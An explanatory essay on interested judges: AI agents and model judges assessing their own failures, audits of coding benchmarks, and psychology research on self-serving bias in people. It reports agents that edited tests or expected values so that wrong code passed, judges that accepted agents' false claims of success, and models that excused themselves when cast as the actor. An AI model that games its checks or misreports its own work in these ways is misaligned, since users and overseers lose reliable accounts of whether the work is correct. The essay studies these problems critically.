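# When the judge of an explanation is also its subject

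## Who judges, who is judged, and what the verdict decides

An interested judge is a person, organisation or machine that decides why something went wrong while standing to gain or lose by the answer. Examples include a manager who reviews their own project and a company that investigates its own product. In the past few years, language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, have also become interested judges, because developers now use them both to do work and to check it. Psychologists, accident investigators and AI researchers have all studied how far people can trust such a judge's verdict, and what helps when no better judge is available.

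A user of Pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of Python programs, complained that it ignored type hints, the notes in which a programmer states what kind of value a variable should hold. The complaint later became a task in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems that AI companies used to measure coding agents (language models that read, edit and run code with little supervision). The agent receives the complaint and the program as it was at the time, and writes a patch without seeing the tests. If the patch fails the tests, the agent may have misread the complaint. The complaint may also have been ambiguous, and the agent may have chosen a reasonable reading that the testers did not have in mind. Or the test may have been faulty and the patch fine.

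Each of these possible explanations calls for a different repair. A developer who blames the agent will train it further or pick another. One who blames the wording will rewrite the task, and one who blames the test will fix it and remove the failure from the agent's record. If the developer picks the wrong explanation, the real fault remains. Training an agent against a faulty test can even make the agent worse, because it is then rewarded for matching the test's quirks.

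For the Pyreverse task the answer is fairly clear. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the complaint, so a patch that solves the problem under any other name fails at once with an import error. That diagnosis comes from OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently over 64 runs. At least six engineers looked at each problem, and the audit found material flaws in the tests or the description of 59.4% of them. (OpenAI picked these problems because a model kept failing them, so the share is probably lower among the other 362.)

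Another task in the audit is harder to label. The original change to SymPy, an algebra library, fixed three bugs, and the tests check all three, but the task description mentions only one. Models often fixed that one correctly and still failed. OpenAI classified the task as having tests that check too much. It could equally have classified the description as incomplete, and the remedy would then be to edit the description and leave the tests alone.

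### Four roles

In these cases OpenAI was deciding whether its own model's failures were the model's fault. Such decisions involve four roles. The actor is the person, model or organisation whose conduct needs explaining. The explainer proposes an explanation, and the judge chooses among the proposed explanations. The fourth role belongs to whoever bears the consequences of the verdict, especially when it is wrong.

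| Arrangement | Actor | Explainer | Judge | Who pays for a wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent reviews its own patch | the agent | the agent | the agent | the user who relies on the code |
| A model critiques itself during training | the model | the model | a copy of the model | whoever uses the trained model |
| A developer examines its own model's failures | the model, and the developer that built it | the developer's staff and tools | the developer | users, and the owners of whatever takes the blame |

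Self-review gives three of the roles to one agent. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026) studied 249 runs in which agents wrote engineering simulations, had the chance to test them, and submitted code that turned out to be wrong. In 12.0% of the runs, the agent changed the test, or its reading of the result, and left the code uncorrected. One agent, running on the model Kimi K3, had a correct expected value for a stress calculation, but its code gave a different number. With no one else involved in the decision, the agent in effect ruled that the test was faulty and replaced the expected value with a calculation that matched the code. The revised tests passed, but the code failed three of five independent checks.

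During training, the verdict also changes the actor. *AudioRSI* (2026) describes a method in which a copy of a model that reasons about sound compares several of the model's reasoning paths in pairs. Each path's self-critique reward is its average result against the others, and training adds a weighted share of this to a reward for the correct final answer. When two paths earn the same reward for their answers, only the model's own preference separates them. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a more guarded design for a model that writes and checks mathematical proofs. Its developers trained a proof verifier, then added a check on the verifier to reduce the number of nonexistent faults it reported.

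A developer's inquiry involves more people, and its results may not fit a simple account of self-interest. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, from July 2026, examined SWE-Bench Pro, the benchmark that the company had recommended as a replacement, and estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken. Many of those verdicts blame the task for a model's failure. But the software engineers who reviewed the tasks found 34.1% of them broken, against 27.4% for the company's automated pipeline, so the pipeline excused models less often than the engineers did. Some of the flaws were tests too lax to catch an incomplete fix, which inflate a model's score. OpenAI also had to retract its recommendation. Companies run similar inquiries after real incidents, when they have more to lose.

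An actor still influences a separate judge's verdict if it is the one explaining its actions. *OSReward* (2026) tests models as judges of agents that operate a computer through its screen. The judges relied far more on the agent's own account than on the screenshots, and in two-thirds of all their errors they accepted an incomplete task as a success. In the failures they missed, the agent had typically ended by claiming success.

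### Model judges and what to check them against

A model judge is a language model that scores, compares or approves work. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gave the practice its usual name, "LLM-as-a-judge", and described three forms of it, in which the judge compares two answers, grades a single answer, or grades an answer against a supplied solution. GPT-4's preferences matched people's more than 80% of the time, about as often as people matched one another, which accounts for much of the method's appeal. In mathematics, GPT-4 passed a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials without a supplied solution and in 3 of 20 with one. In one example, GPT-4 could solve the problem when asked separately, but the wrong answers it was judging misled it.

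Judging is on-policy when a model judges what it has just produced, as an agent does when it reviews its own patch. It is off-policy when the model judges fixed material from another source, such as a stored collection of patches by other models. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) draws this distinction because developers often test a monitor on fixed examples and then use it to monitor its own actions, where it may do worse.

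Checking whether a judge is right requires a reference verdict, which is the best independent answer available, such as a test result, a fault that an experimenter planted, or the view of an outside panel. Khullar and colleagues use the benchmark's test suite to settle whether a patch is correct. This is sensible when the question is whether the patch works, but much less helpful when one of the candidate explanations is that the test is faulty. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an outside audit of 100 tasks that appeared the day after OpenAI recommended that benchmark, contains an extreme case. In a program called flipt, a bug made the operator "is not one of" behave exactly like "is one of". The programmers later fixed it, but the benchmark uses the old tests, so an agent that builds the operator correctly will fail them.

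Often there is no reference verdict. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) analyses 20,574 real sessions between developers and coding agents. Failure to follow instructions was the most common cause, at 36.49%. But in 26.85% of cases the conversation showed a failure without showing its cause, and among cases of faulty code that share rose to 49.50%. In such cases a judge could easily favour one side, and the bias would be hard to prove.

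### Three reasons for siding with oneself

A judge that keeps finding for its own side may be right. An agent that blames the Pyreverse test is correct, whether or not it benefits from saying so, and a very capable agent on a badly built benchmark should often blame the benchmark. A high rate of self-acquittal is weak evidence of anything until someone compares the agent's verdicts with reference verdicts.

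The judge may also miss an error without being lenient, because it shares the blind spot that caused the error. In 28.5% of the runs that Hamdi and colleagues studied, the code and the agent's own reference calculations contained the same mistake or unchecked assumption. In one of these runs, Kimi K3 misread the meaning of a material parameter and built the misreading into both the program and the expected results. The program passed every one of the agent's tests but failed four of five independent checks.

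Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, tested whether models accept their own wrong answers more readily than those of other models. Six models that answer questions about medical images each judged wrong answers from all six, in a fresh conversation and without being told which model had produced them. After adjusting for each judge's general leniency and for how easily each model's errors got past any judge, the researchers found that the odds of a judge accepting a wrong answer were 2.32 to 8.53 times higher when the answer was its own. The judges may still have recognised familiar phrasing. But when the models solved the same problems again without seeing their earlier answers, they made the same or a compatible error 79.0% of the time, which a blind spot explains better than favouritism does.

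Self-review can also miss a fault simply because the reviewer never tested for it. The coding agent in *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) wrote correct code, but its tests never checked that certain keys stayed tied to the right user. When the experimenters planted a fault at that point, all the agent's tests passed, but an independent verifier caught it.

Separate models can share blind spots, so a judge with no stake in the verdict may still accept a bad explanation because it misses the same flaws. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' errors grow more alike as the models become more capable. It is less clear how much having the same developer matters. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports substantially more overlap between models from the same developer, but *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), which studied model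 judges specifically, found about as much overlap across providers as within them.

The remaining reason is a stake, meaning anything that makes one verdict better for the judge than another. Reward, reputation, cost and consistency with what the judge has already said all count. A stake doesn't require motives or feelings. A training procedure that rewards a model for approving its own work will strengthen whatever tendencies lead to approval.

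In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) show that a short note about the consequences of a verdict can change it. Three model judges marked the same 1,520 responses as safe or unsafe, while the researchers varied a note in the instructions about whether the scores would lead to the judged model being retrained, shut down or released to millions of users. In the largest shift they highlight, the share of borderline responses marked unsafe fell from 33.1% to 23.3%. The average shift on the two safety benchmarks was only about three percentage points, and some of the 58 comparisons out of 72 that they count as lenient showed no change. A keyword search of one judge's written reasoning across 4,560 judgments found no mention of the consequences.

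Strictly speaking, the judges in that experiment had no stake of their own, since the consequences fell on the model they were judging. The result also fits badly with a calculating motive, since the prospect of release to millions should make a careful judge stricter, but it made these judges more lenient. Still, the text was the same in every condition, so a shared blind spot cannot explain the change.

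### A shifted threshold and lost discrimination

Signal detection theory separates two ways a judge can go wrong. In each case, the judge has some evidence that the model was at fault, and it blames the model if that evidence is strong enough to pass a threshold. Sensitivity, d′, measures how far apart the strength of the evidence is in guilty and innocent cases. The criterion, c, is the threshold's position. If H is the share of guilty cases in which the judge blames the model, F is the share of innocent cases in which it does so, and z is the function that converts a proportion into a distance on the normal curve, then d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½[z(H) + z(F)].

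In an invented example, 60 of 100 failures are the model's fault and 40 have some other cause, such as an ambiguous instruction or a faulty test. A neutral judge detects 80% of the model's faults (48) and wrongly blames the model in 20% of the other cases (8). It blames the model 56 times and is right about 80 of the 100 failures, 48 that were the model's fault and 32 that were not. A strict judge is equally able to tell the model's faults from other causes, but it requires more evidence before it blames the model. It detects 50% of the faults (30) and wrongly blames the model in about 5% of the other cases (2). It blames the model 32 times and is right about 68 of the failures.

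Now add a muddled judge, which detects 40% of the faults and wrongly blames the model in 20% of the other cases.

| Judge | Faults detected (of 60) | Wrong blame (of 40) | Times it blames the model | Times it is right | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 48 | 8 | 56 | 80 | 1.68 |
| Strict | 30 | 2 | 32 | 68 | 1.68 |
| Muddled | 24 | 8 | 32 | 56 | 0.59 |

The strict judge and the muddled judge blame the model equally often, so counting their verdicts is not enough to tell them apart. But they need different repairs. The strict judge has the information it needs but sets its threshold for blame too high, and moving the threshold back makes it right 80 times again. If the muddled judge lowers its threshold until it catches 48 faults, it will also wrongly blame the model in about 24 of the 40 other cases and be right only 64 times. It needs better evidence, or another judge should replace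 it.

When the strict judge blames the model, it is right 30 times out of 32, so an admission of fault from such a judge deserves a good deal of trust. An acquittal deserves very little, because only 38 of the judge's 68 acquittals were right, which is not much better than a coin toss.

A high bar is justified if a wrongful accusation does more than three times as much harm as a missed fault, because the strict judge misses 18 more faults than the neutral one but makes 6 fewer wrongful accusations. If the accusations harm the developer and the missed faults harm its users, the developer may prefer the strict judge, but the users would not.

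In theory, the two kinds of damage have separate causes. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, writes that changing the payoffs moves the criterion and leaves sensitivity alone, while degrading the signal does the reverse. Some of the results from Gupta and colleagues look like a moved criterion. On one benchmark, the threat of shutdown lowered the share of overtly harmful responses that one judge marked unsafe from 96.0% to 92.0%, and the share of clearly safe ones from 10.0% to 7.3%. But the two effects are not always separate in language models. Cacioli expected temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to act like a change of payoffs, but over 168,000 trials it changed sensitivity as well. Khullar and colleagues found that self-review of code can also damage discrimination, and telling a judge with that problem to be harder on itself will not fix it.

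## How people explain their own failures and judge disputes in which they have a stake

Psychologists were trying to distinguish the effects of having a stake from honest error long before language models were reviewing their own code. Some of their experiments ask people to explain their own successes and failures. Others assign people to one side of a dispute and ask them what a neutral party would decide. The dispute experiments separate the possible causes better, mainly because the experimenter can give both sides the same evidence.

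### Credit for success, excuses for failure

In the standard attribution experiment, a participant takes a test, such as a set of anagrams, and the experimenter reports a good or poor result chosen at random. The participant then rates how much ability, effort, task difficulty and luck contributed to the result. Ability and effort count as internal causes, and difficulty and luck as external ones. Self-serving attribution means taking more credit for success than blame for failure, so it appears as higher ratings for internal causes after success than after failure.

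Mezulis, Abramson and colleagues (2004), in *Is There a Universal Positivity Bias in Attributions?*, pooled 503 effect sizes from 266 studies and found an average d of 0.96. Here d is the difference between the average ratings after success and after failure, divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of individual ratings). If both sets of ratings follow normal curves of equal width, a d of 0.96 means that a random rating from the success group will be more self-crediting than a random rating from the failure group about 75% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no bias.

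| Sample | Average d | Chance that a random success rating is the more self-crediting |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | 0.96 | 75% |
| United States | 1.05 | 77% |
| Other Western countries | 0.70 | 69% |
| Asia | 0.30 | 58% |
| People with anxiety | 0.46 | 63% |
| People with depression | 0.21 | 56% |

The self-serving bias appeared in nearly all the samples and was largest in children and older adults. *Exploring Causes of the Self-serving Bias* (Shepperd, Malone and Sweeny, 2008) links the cultural difference to self-esteem, which depends more on personal achievement in Western countries. It also cites evidence that people from Eastern cultures are more inclined to favour their group, attributing its successes to the group and its failures to outside causes.

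The pattern also holds for sports results, which matter more to athletes than a made-up test score does to most people. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of self-serving attribution biases in the competitive context* (Allen, Robson and colleagues, 2019) combined 69 studies of 10,515 athletes. For personal results, the standardised difference, which reads like d, was 0.62, or about 67% on the scale used in the table. Athletes explained team results in much the same way (0.63), crediting wins to the team and blaming losses on something outside it. Their tendency to claim more personal responsibility for team wins than for team losses was weaker (0.28, from only four effect sizes). The researchers found some publication bias, so the true averages are probably a little lower.

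None of these numbers measures how wrong people are, because most matches have no reference verdict to compare their explanations with. Laboratory experiments provide a better reference, since the experimenter knows that neither ability nor effort produced the score. But the participant doesn't know that and has to make a reasonable guess.

### What an unbiased person would conclude

Miller and Ross (1975), in *Self-Serving Biases in the Attribution of Causality*, argued that reasonable guessing, without any wish to look good, might explain most of the pattern. They reviewed experiments and found that people took credit for success, but found little support for the idea that people protect themselves after failure. They suggested three reasons why people might credit themselves for success. People usually intend and expect to succeed, and they more readily credit themselves with a result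 they expected. When someone tries harder and does better, they can see that the improvement came with the effort, but they see no such link when they fail constantly. People also tend to judge how much control they have by the times they got what they wanted.

Shepperd and colleagues give the example of a boy who asks a girl for a date. She declines, so he tries again with better clothes, a haircut and flowers. After several refusals, he may reasonably decide that the problem is not him, because he has changed everything he could and she still says no.

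Suppose a student thinks there is a 10% chance that she lacks the ability to pass an exam and, independently, a 30% chance that the exam is badly made. She will fail if either is true and pass otherwise, so her chance of failing is 1 − (0.9 × 0.7), or 37%. If she fails, Bayes' rule gives a 27% probability (0.10 / 0.37) that she lacks the ability and an 81% probability (0.30 / 0.37) that the exam is bad. (These add up to more than 100% because both can be true.) She can therefore conclude, without any vanity, that the exam is three times as likely to be at fault as her ability. An examiner who trusts the exam and hardly knows the student might start with the two probabilities reversed, and would be just as reasonable in reaching the opposite conclusion.

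Random test results do not remove this problem, because the student had expectations before she took the test. There is good evidence that expectations matter. Early studies found the bias more often in men than in women, but men expected to do well at some of the tasks, such as darts. Shepperd and colleagues report that the difference reversed when researchers chose tasks at which women expected to excel and men expected to do badly. The low figure for people with depression is also consistent with this, since they often expect to fail.

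An experiment that Miller himself published in 1976 is harder for this account to explain. He told some participants that their test was well validated and others that it was new and unproven. If the student's doubt about the exam falls from 30% to 5%, the probability that she lacks the ability, given that she fails, rises from 27% to 69%. People who trust the test should therefore blame themselves more for failing it, which should narrow the difference between the success and failure groups, but Miller found that the difference widened. This doesn't settle the matter, because some of the widening could come from people taking extra credit for passing a meaningful test. Still, the result fits the idea that people defend their self-esteem most when most of it is at risk.

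People might also give flattering explanations that they do not believe. If so, they should boast more in public than in private, but the reverse can happen. In one experiment that Shepperd and colleagues describe, participants claimed more credit for a group's success when they thought the group would not see their claims. *Self-Serving Bias and Self-Deception*, a review of the evidence on whether people believe their own flattering claims, cites students who inflated their college entrance scores even though they knew the researchers would check them against the university's records. Those students may have exaggerated so often that they misremembered their scores.

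A similar pattern can arise when people have different information. When spouses each estimate their share of the household work, the two shares tend to add up to more than 100%, because each remembers their own contributions better. Ross and Sicoly (1979), in *Egocentric Biases in Availability and Attribution*, found that spouses also overestimated their share of unflattering things such as starting arguments, which someone protecting their reputation would be unlikely to do.

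### Actors and observers

In 1972 the psychologists Edward Jones and Richard Nisbett proposed that people tend to explain their own conduct by circumstances and other people's by character or ability, a pattern known as the actor-observer asymmetry. For example, someone who trips blames the uneven pavement, while a bystander thinks them clumsy. Jones and Nisbett thought that self-esteem might contribute, but they put more weight on what each person sees and knows. The observer is watching the actor, who is watching the situation. The actor also knows how differently they have behaved on other occasions, which the observer usually doesn't.

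*The Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Attribution* (Malle, 2006) pooled 173 published studies and found almost no asymmetry on average, although textbooks had treated it as well established. The average d was between −0.016 and 0.095, depending on how it was calculated. Even the higher figure amounts to about 53% on the scale used above, where 50% means no difference. The asymmetry did appear in some conditions, such as when the researchers portrayed the actor as unusual, the events were hypothetical, the actor and observer knew each other well, or people explained events in their own words and the researchers coded the answers.

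The average also combines two opposite effects that roughly cancel out. Actors blamed circumstances more than observers did for negative events, but gave themselves more of the credit for positive ones, which is again self-serving attribution. Actors know more than observers about the situation whether things go well or badly, so that difference in knowledge alone can't easily explain the reversal. A stake in the outcome would explain it, but so would an expectation of success. It follows that actors are not generally poor judges of causes, and that most of their errors should come when they have failed.

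### The same case file from two sides

Outside the laboratory, people in a dispute usually differ in more than their stake. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) describes a field study of teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania that found self-serving judgements of fairness. But negotiators may state a position for tactical reasons, and people who choose to represent a union may already have shared its views.

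Experimenters can deal with the second problem by assigning people to sides. Thompson and Loewenstein (1992), in *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict*, had people bargain under the threat of a strike that would cost both sides money. The more the two sides' ideas of fairness diverged, the longer the strikes lasted. But the divergence may not have caused the longer strikes, since stubbornness could lead people both to overrate their own case and to refuse to settle.

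Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995) ran a bargaining experiment in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, and Autor (2006) describes its design in his lecture notes, *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*. Two participants receive the same 27 pages of testimony from a real Texas case in which a motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000. Each participant guesses what a judge awarded and says what settlement would be fair. A guess within $5,000 of the actual award earns a $1 bonus. The two then have 30 minutes to settle, and they are paid $1 in real money for every $10,000 in the case. Every five minutes without agreement costs each of them $5,000 in legal fees. If they never agree, the judge's award of $30,560 applies.

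Half the pairs learned who was the plaintiff and who was the defendant before they read the file, and the other half learned it afterwards, just before they bargained. Both groups had the same money at stake, so the only difference was whether they knew their roles while reading. Among pairs who knew their roles first, 28% failed to settle, compared with 6% of those who learned them later.

If people were only bargaining hard for money, it should not have mattered whether they read the file before or after learning their stake. Stubborn personalities can't explain the result either, because the experimenters assigned the order. Much of the bias from having a stake seems to arise while a person is taking in the evidence, and someone who has already read the file neutrally seems to find it harder to skew their estimate later. This suggests working out what happened before finding out who will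 bear the consequences, but people who review their own failures can rarely do that.

The size of the effect is less certain. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory, and again fewer pairs settled when they knew their roles first. But the effect was much smaller, and a Bayesian analysis of the new data gave most of the credibility to a model with no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner still count the replication as a success, which seems generous. How participants weighed the legal arguments statistically accounted for the whole effect of knowing one's role. That fits the original explanation, although the experiment did not randomly assign how people weighed the arguments.

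There is firmer evidence that taking a side changes people's predictions. *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention* (Spamann, 2020) used a class exercise with 391 students at two leading American law schools. In groups of three, the students held a mock Supreme Court hearing of an insider trading case, with one arguing for the government, one arguing for the defendant and one acting as judge. Afterwards they predicted in an anonymous survey which side would win. About 50% of the students who had argued for the government predicted that it would win, compared with 40% of the judges and 20% of those who had argued for the defendant. Most classes had received their roles less than an hour before, and the gap was about the same in the one class that had them five days ahead.

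A randomly assigned role is no evidence about the law, so it gives a reasonable person no reason to change their prediction. As Spamann notes, if the two sides' predictions differ systematically, at least one side must be wrong, even when nobody knows the right answer. The gap does not show which side is wrong or how many people are. A difference of 30 percentage points would appear if 70% of the students were unbiased and the rest backed their own side. The students had also just argued their case aloud, which may have contributed as much to the gap as the role did.

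### Auditors and forensic experts

Auditors have more practice than students at being impartial, and they work under professional rules. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 auditors from one of the four largest American accounting firms five invented cases in which the accounting rules had no clear answer. Half read that the company had hired them as its auditor, and half that they were working for an outside investor considering investing in it. Nine auditors later withdrew their answers. Those who imagined working for the company approved 29% of the accounts, compared with 21% for those who imagined working for the investor.

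That difference is modest, but the manipulation was only a line of text about an imaginary client. The auditors also had unusual reasons to be careful. The consent form had "Auditor independence and bias" in its title, and all of them had recently come from Arthur Andersen, which had collapsed after a conviction for obstructing justice. The auditors' own valuations differed in the same direction, but not by enough to rule out chance (p = 0.081).

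The cases had no right answers, so the result doesn't show whether the company's auditors lowered their threshold for approval or became worse at telling good accounts from bad. An auditor may also reasonably think that an investor wants more caution than a company does, in which case the two groups were answering slightly different questions.

The same researchers' next experiment used a benchmark set by eight professors of accounting and finance, who had valued a company at $14 million. The 112 participants, who were not auditors, worked in groups of four as the company's buyer, its seller, and an agent for each. All four read the same material. The agents advised their clients openly and then privately gave the experimenter their own valuation, which they were told to make as impartial as they could. An agent whose private valuation came within $3 million of the professors' figure earned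 an extra $3.

The sellers' agents valued the company at $17.6 million on average and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million. Some agents received a flat fee, some a share of their client's gains, and some the hope of future business, but the form of payment did not significantly affect the gap between the two sides. An agent on a flat fee gained nothing by favouring the client and risked losing the accuracy payment, so greed is a poor explanation. In a third experiment everyone received a flat fee, and the gap remained, at $16.5 million against $11.3 million. It didn't change significantly whether agents chatted with their clients beforehand or never met them.

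Moore and colleagues infer from this that affiliation biases private judgement more than money does. The comparison with money is hard to establish because there were only about nine agents for each combination of side and payment, so a moderate effect of money could easily have gone unnoticed. The sums were also tiny compared with the fees for a real audit. Some of the gap may also come from a wish to be consistent, because the agents had committed themselves to public advice before they gave their private figure.

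Lawyers choose expert witnesses who are likely to agree with them, which makes it hard to tell whether being hired by one side also biases an expert. To remove that selection, Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, deceived 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists into believing that they were consulting for either the prosecution or the defence. All of them scored the same offenders on two standard instruments for estimating the risk of reoffending. Those who thought they worked for the prosecution tended to give higher scores, with an effect size (Cohen's d) of up to 0.85. At that size, a random prosecution expert would give an offender a higher score than a random defence expert about 73% of the time.

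*Predicting Sexual Crime*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a realistic procedure. The experts trained for two days, came back a few weeks later and met an actor who played the lawyer on their side. Then they worked through four real case files for $400. The bias was much larger on the instrument that left more to the expert's judgement.

The experiment's realism makes its result harder to interpret. The actors made mildly partisan remarks, such as that not every sex offender poses a high risk, and hinted at future paid work. The two groups therefore differed in what they had heard and what they might earn, as well as in whose side they were on. The experiment shows convincingly that being hired by one side can change an expert's scores, but it doesn't show which part of being hired causes the change.

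In other experiments, participants no longer have a stake when they give their verdict. Engel and Glöckner (2013), in *Role Induced Bias in Court*, had lay people sketch the pleadings in a criminal case as an intern for the prosecution or the defence. As Spamann reports, the bias persisted after the role ended, when participants had no reason to favour either side. He takes this as a sign of coherence-based reasoning, in which people who start to lean towards a conclusion reassess each piece of evidence until it all supports that conclusion. The reassessment persists after the role ends, though a motive may have started the process. A judge may therefore remain biased after their interest in the case ends.

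In all these experiments the evidence was fixed. A real investigator also decides what to ask and how hard to press, so a mistaken belief can affect the evidence itself. Autor describes an experiment by Kassin, Goldstein and Savitsky (2003) in which interrogators questioned suspects about a mock theft. Some interrogators had heard that 80% of suspects were guilty, others that only 20% were. These expectations substantially affected their verdicts, and they reported pressing hardest on suspects who were innocent. Outsiders who listened to recordings judged 40% of the suspects guilty when the interrogator had expected guilt, compared with 30% when the interrogator had expected innocence. That last difference could be due to chance (p < 0.08), but if it is real, the bias of whoever collects the evidence can affect an independent judge's verdict.

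### Why warnings and disclosure do so little

People know that interests distort judgement, but they mostly notice it in others. Pronin, Gilovich and Ross (2004) explain this bias blind spot in *Objectivity in the Eye of the Beholder*. People tend to feel that they see things as they are, so when someone disagrees, they look for whatever is distorting the other person's view. When they wonder whether they are biased themselves, they search their own thoughts, where bias leaves little trace, and are reassured to find only reasons. They give less weight to another person's report of having found no bias. On this account, the blind spot may flatter people, but it doesn't depend on a wish for flattery, so even a perfectly sincere judge would have it.

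The agents in the experiments by Moore and colleagues had a milder version of this, admitting that their role had influenced them but badly underestimating how much. In the first experiment, the buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their valuations by $0.13 million on average, but those valuations were $4.2 million below the professors' figure. In the other, 57% of all agents bet that they had come within $1.5 million of the professors' figure, but only 25% had. The forensic experts did no better when shown their results. Murrie told Pacific Standard, for its article *Bias in the Court*, that when he asked participants who was most vulnerable to this bias, they typically named people in the opposite kind of job from their own.

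Telling people about the bias has little effect. Spamann reminded half the students in two of his classes, before they made their predictions, that they had been advocates and that he now wanted the opinion of "a neutral, sober observer". The gap between the two sides was 26 percentage points with the reminder and 31 without it. The margin of error is too wide to rule out a useful improvement, but in an earlier test, reported in *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997), informing people about the bias changed neither their predictions nor how often they settled. Participants expected their opponents to be biased but thought they were immune themselves.

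A slightly more demanding task, writing down the weaknesses in one's own case, worked much better. In the same motorcycle case, Babcock and colleagues asked 23 of the 49 pairs to do this before they negotiated. Only one of those pairs failed to settle, compared with nine of the other 26. The gap between the two sides' predictions of the judge's award fell from about $21,800 to $4,700, and their legal costs halved.

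Writing down the weaknesses of their case changed people's predictions, which should not have happened if they already knew those weaknesses and were only hiding them. The result therefore supports the view that a stake biases people largely by directing their attention. The test isn't quite clean, because the instructions also told plaintiffs that awards are often lower than they expect, and told defendants that awards are often higher. Some participants may simply have adjusted their predictions to match. But a technique from Schweizer (2018), which Spamann cites, also removed the bias by having participants estimate the probability of each element of the case separately, then showing them what those estimates implied when combined by Bayes' rule.

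A more common remedy is to have judges declare their interest and let the audience adjust for it. This assumes that the audience knows how large the bias is, which the judges themselves evidently do not, and that the declaration does not change the judges' behaviour. According to Martin's summary of their 2002 article on accounting scandals, Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore doubted both assumptions and warned that disclosure might make auditors more biased.

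Cain, Loewenstein and Moore tested the effect of disclosing an adviser's conflict of interest in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). Participants guessed the value of a jar of coins seen only briefly and from a distance. An adviser who had examined the jar up close gave each of them a suggestion. When the experimenters paid advisers for the accuracy of the guesser's answer, the advisers suggested about $16 on average. When they paid advisers more for higher guesses and kept this secret, the suggestions rose to about $20. When they told the guessers about this arrangement, the suggestions rose again, to about $24. Guessers who knew about the arrangement discounted the advice more, but not by enough to offset the extra exaggeration, so advisers earned more and guessers earned less than when it was kept secret.

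The researchers suggested that advisers may exaggerate more because they expect the guesser to discount what they say, or because they feel free to exaggerate once they have given fair warning. Either reason could apply to a company that announces its interest and then investigates itself. But these advisers could not avoid their conflict of interest, and disclosure can work differently when people have a choice. In *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) let advisers decide whether to accept a conflict, and those who would have to disclose it were more likely to turn it down.

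## Whom language models blame when a task fails

One agent asks another to clean up a code file that contains unused functions. The second agent deletes twelve lines, leaves the tests alone and reports that it has finished, but the result is not what the first agent wanted. The request may have been too vague, or the second agent may have failed to ask an obvious question. In *Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) assembled 200 failures of this kind and asked six language models for the main cause of each. Every model answered twice, once as the agent that had done the work and once as a reviewer.

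GPT-5.1 wrote the scenarios, which cover ten fields such as coding, translation and customer service, under instructions to leave the cause open to debate. In half of them an assistant serves a human user, and in the other half one agent carries out another agent's plan. The transcript stays the same in both positions. Only the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start) changes, telling the model either that it did the work or that another agent did. The model must then choose between an internal cause, which means the agent's own fault, and an external one, such as the request or the circumstances. The researchers' counts give these totals:

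| Model | Human user: blames agent as actor (of 100) | As reviewer | Planning agent: blames agent as actor (of 100) | As reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 95 | 99 | 45 | 65 |
| GPT-5 | 73 | 94 | 43 | 56 |
| GPT-5 mini | 80 | 96 | 37 | 55 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 85 | 96 | 39 | 62 |
| QwQ-32B | 77 | 92 | 32 | 53 |
| Qwen3-4B | 55 | 80 | 35 | 61 |

All six models blamed the agent less often when the prompt cast them as that agent. The gap ranges from 4 to 25 percentage points with a human user and from 13 to 26 with a planning agent. Li and colleagues' headline figure is that switching position changes the verdict in over 20% of cases for most models, but this includes changes in the opposite direction, which a merely inconsistent model would also produce. With a human user, GPT-5.1 changed only six verdicts, five of them in its own favour when cast as the agent, which could easily be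 chance.

The kind of partner mattered even more than the position. When the other party was a human user, the models mostly blamed the agent, whether or not they were playing it. Li and colleagues describe this as siding with the user. The blame may also be partly deserved, because their instructions to GPT-5.1 had the user leave out a constraint that "seems obvious to a human", and a fair judge might well blame an assistant for missing it. In either case, if an actor accepts the blame 95 times out of 100, each admission is only weak evidence that it was at fault.

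The gap does not show which role gives the wrong answers, because the scenarios have no reference verdicts and nobody asked the models to judge from a neutral position. The reviewer's prompt assigns the model to check quality, which may make it harsher, so some of the gap could come from the reviewer's severity rather than the actor's leniency. However, the gap could be larger in real use, because the actor had only been told that it had acted, and Khullar and colleagues found leniency to be strongest towards actions that a model had just generated.

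Li and colleagues present the result as a well-established human bias that models have inherited. They cite Malle's review, but that review found almost no actor-observer asymmetry on average. Li and colleagues also tested only failures, where self-serving attribution would produce the same gap. Only scenarios in which the task succeeds could distinguish it from actor-observer asymmetry.

### Training a model to give the same verdict from both positions

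To train a model out of this habit, Li and colleagues needed failures with known causes. They used a system in which one component retrieves evidence and another uses it to answer questions about company finances or to write database queries. If the retrieved evidence lacks something essential, the cause is external to the answering component. If the evidence is complete and the answer is still wrong, the cause is internal. (The rule excuses the answering component whenever evidence is missing, even if it would have blundered anyway.)

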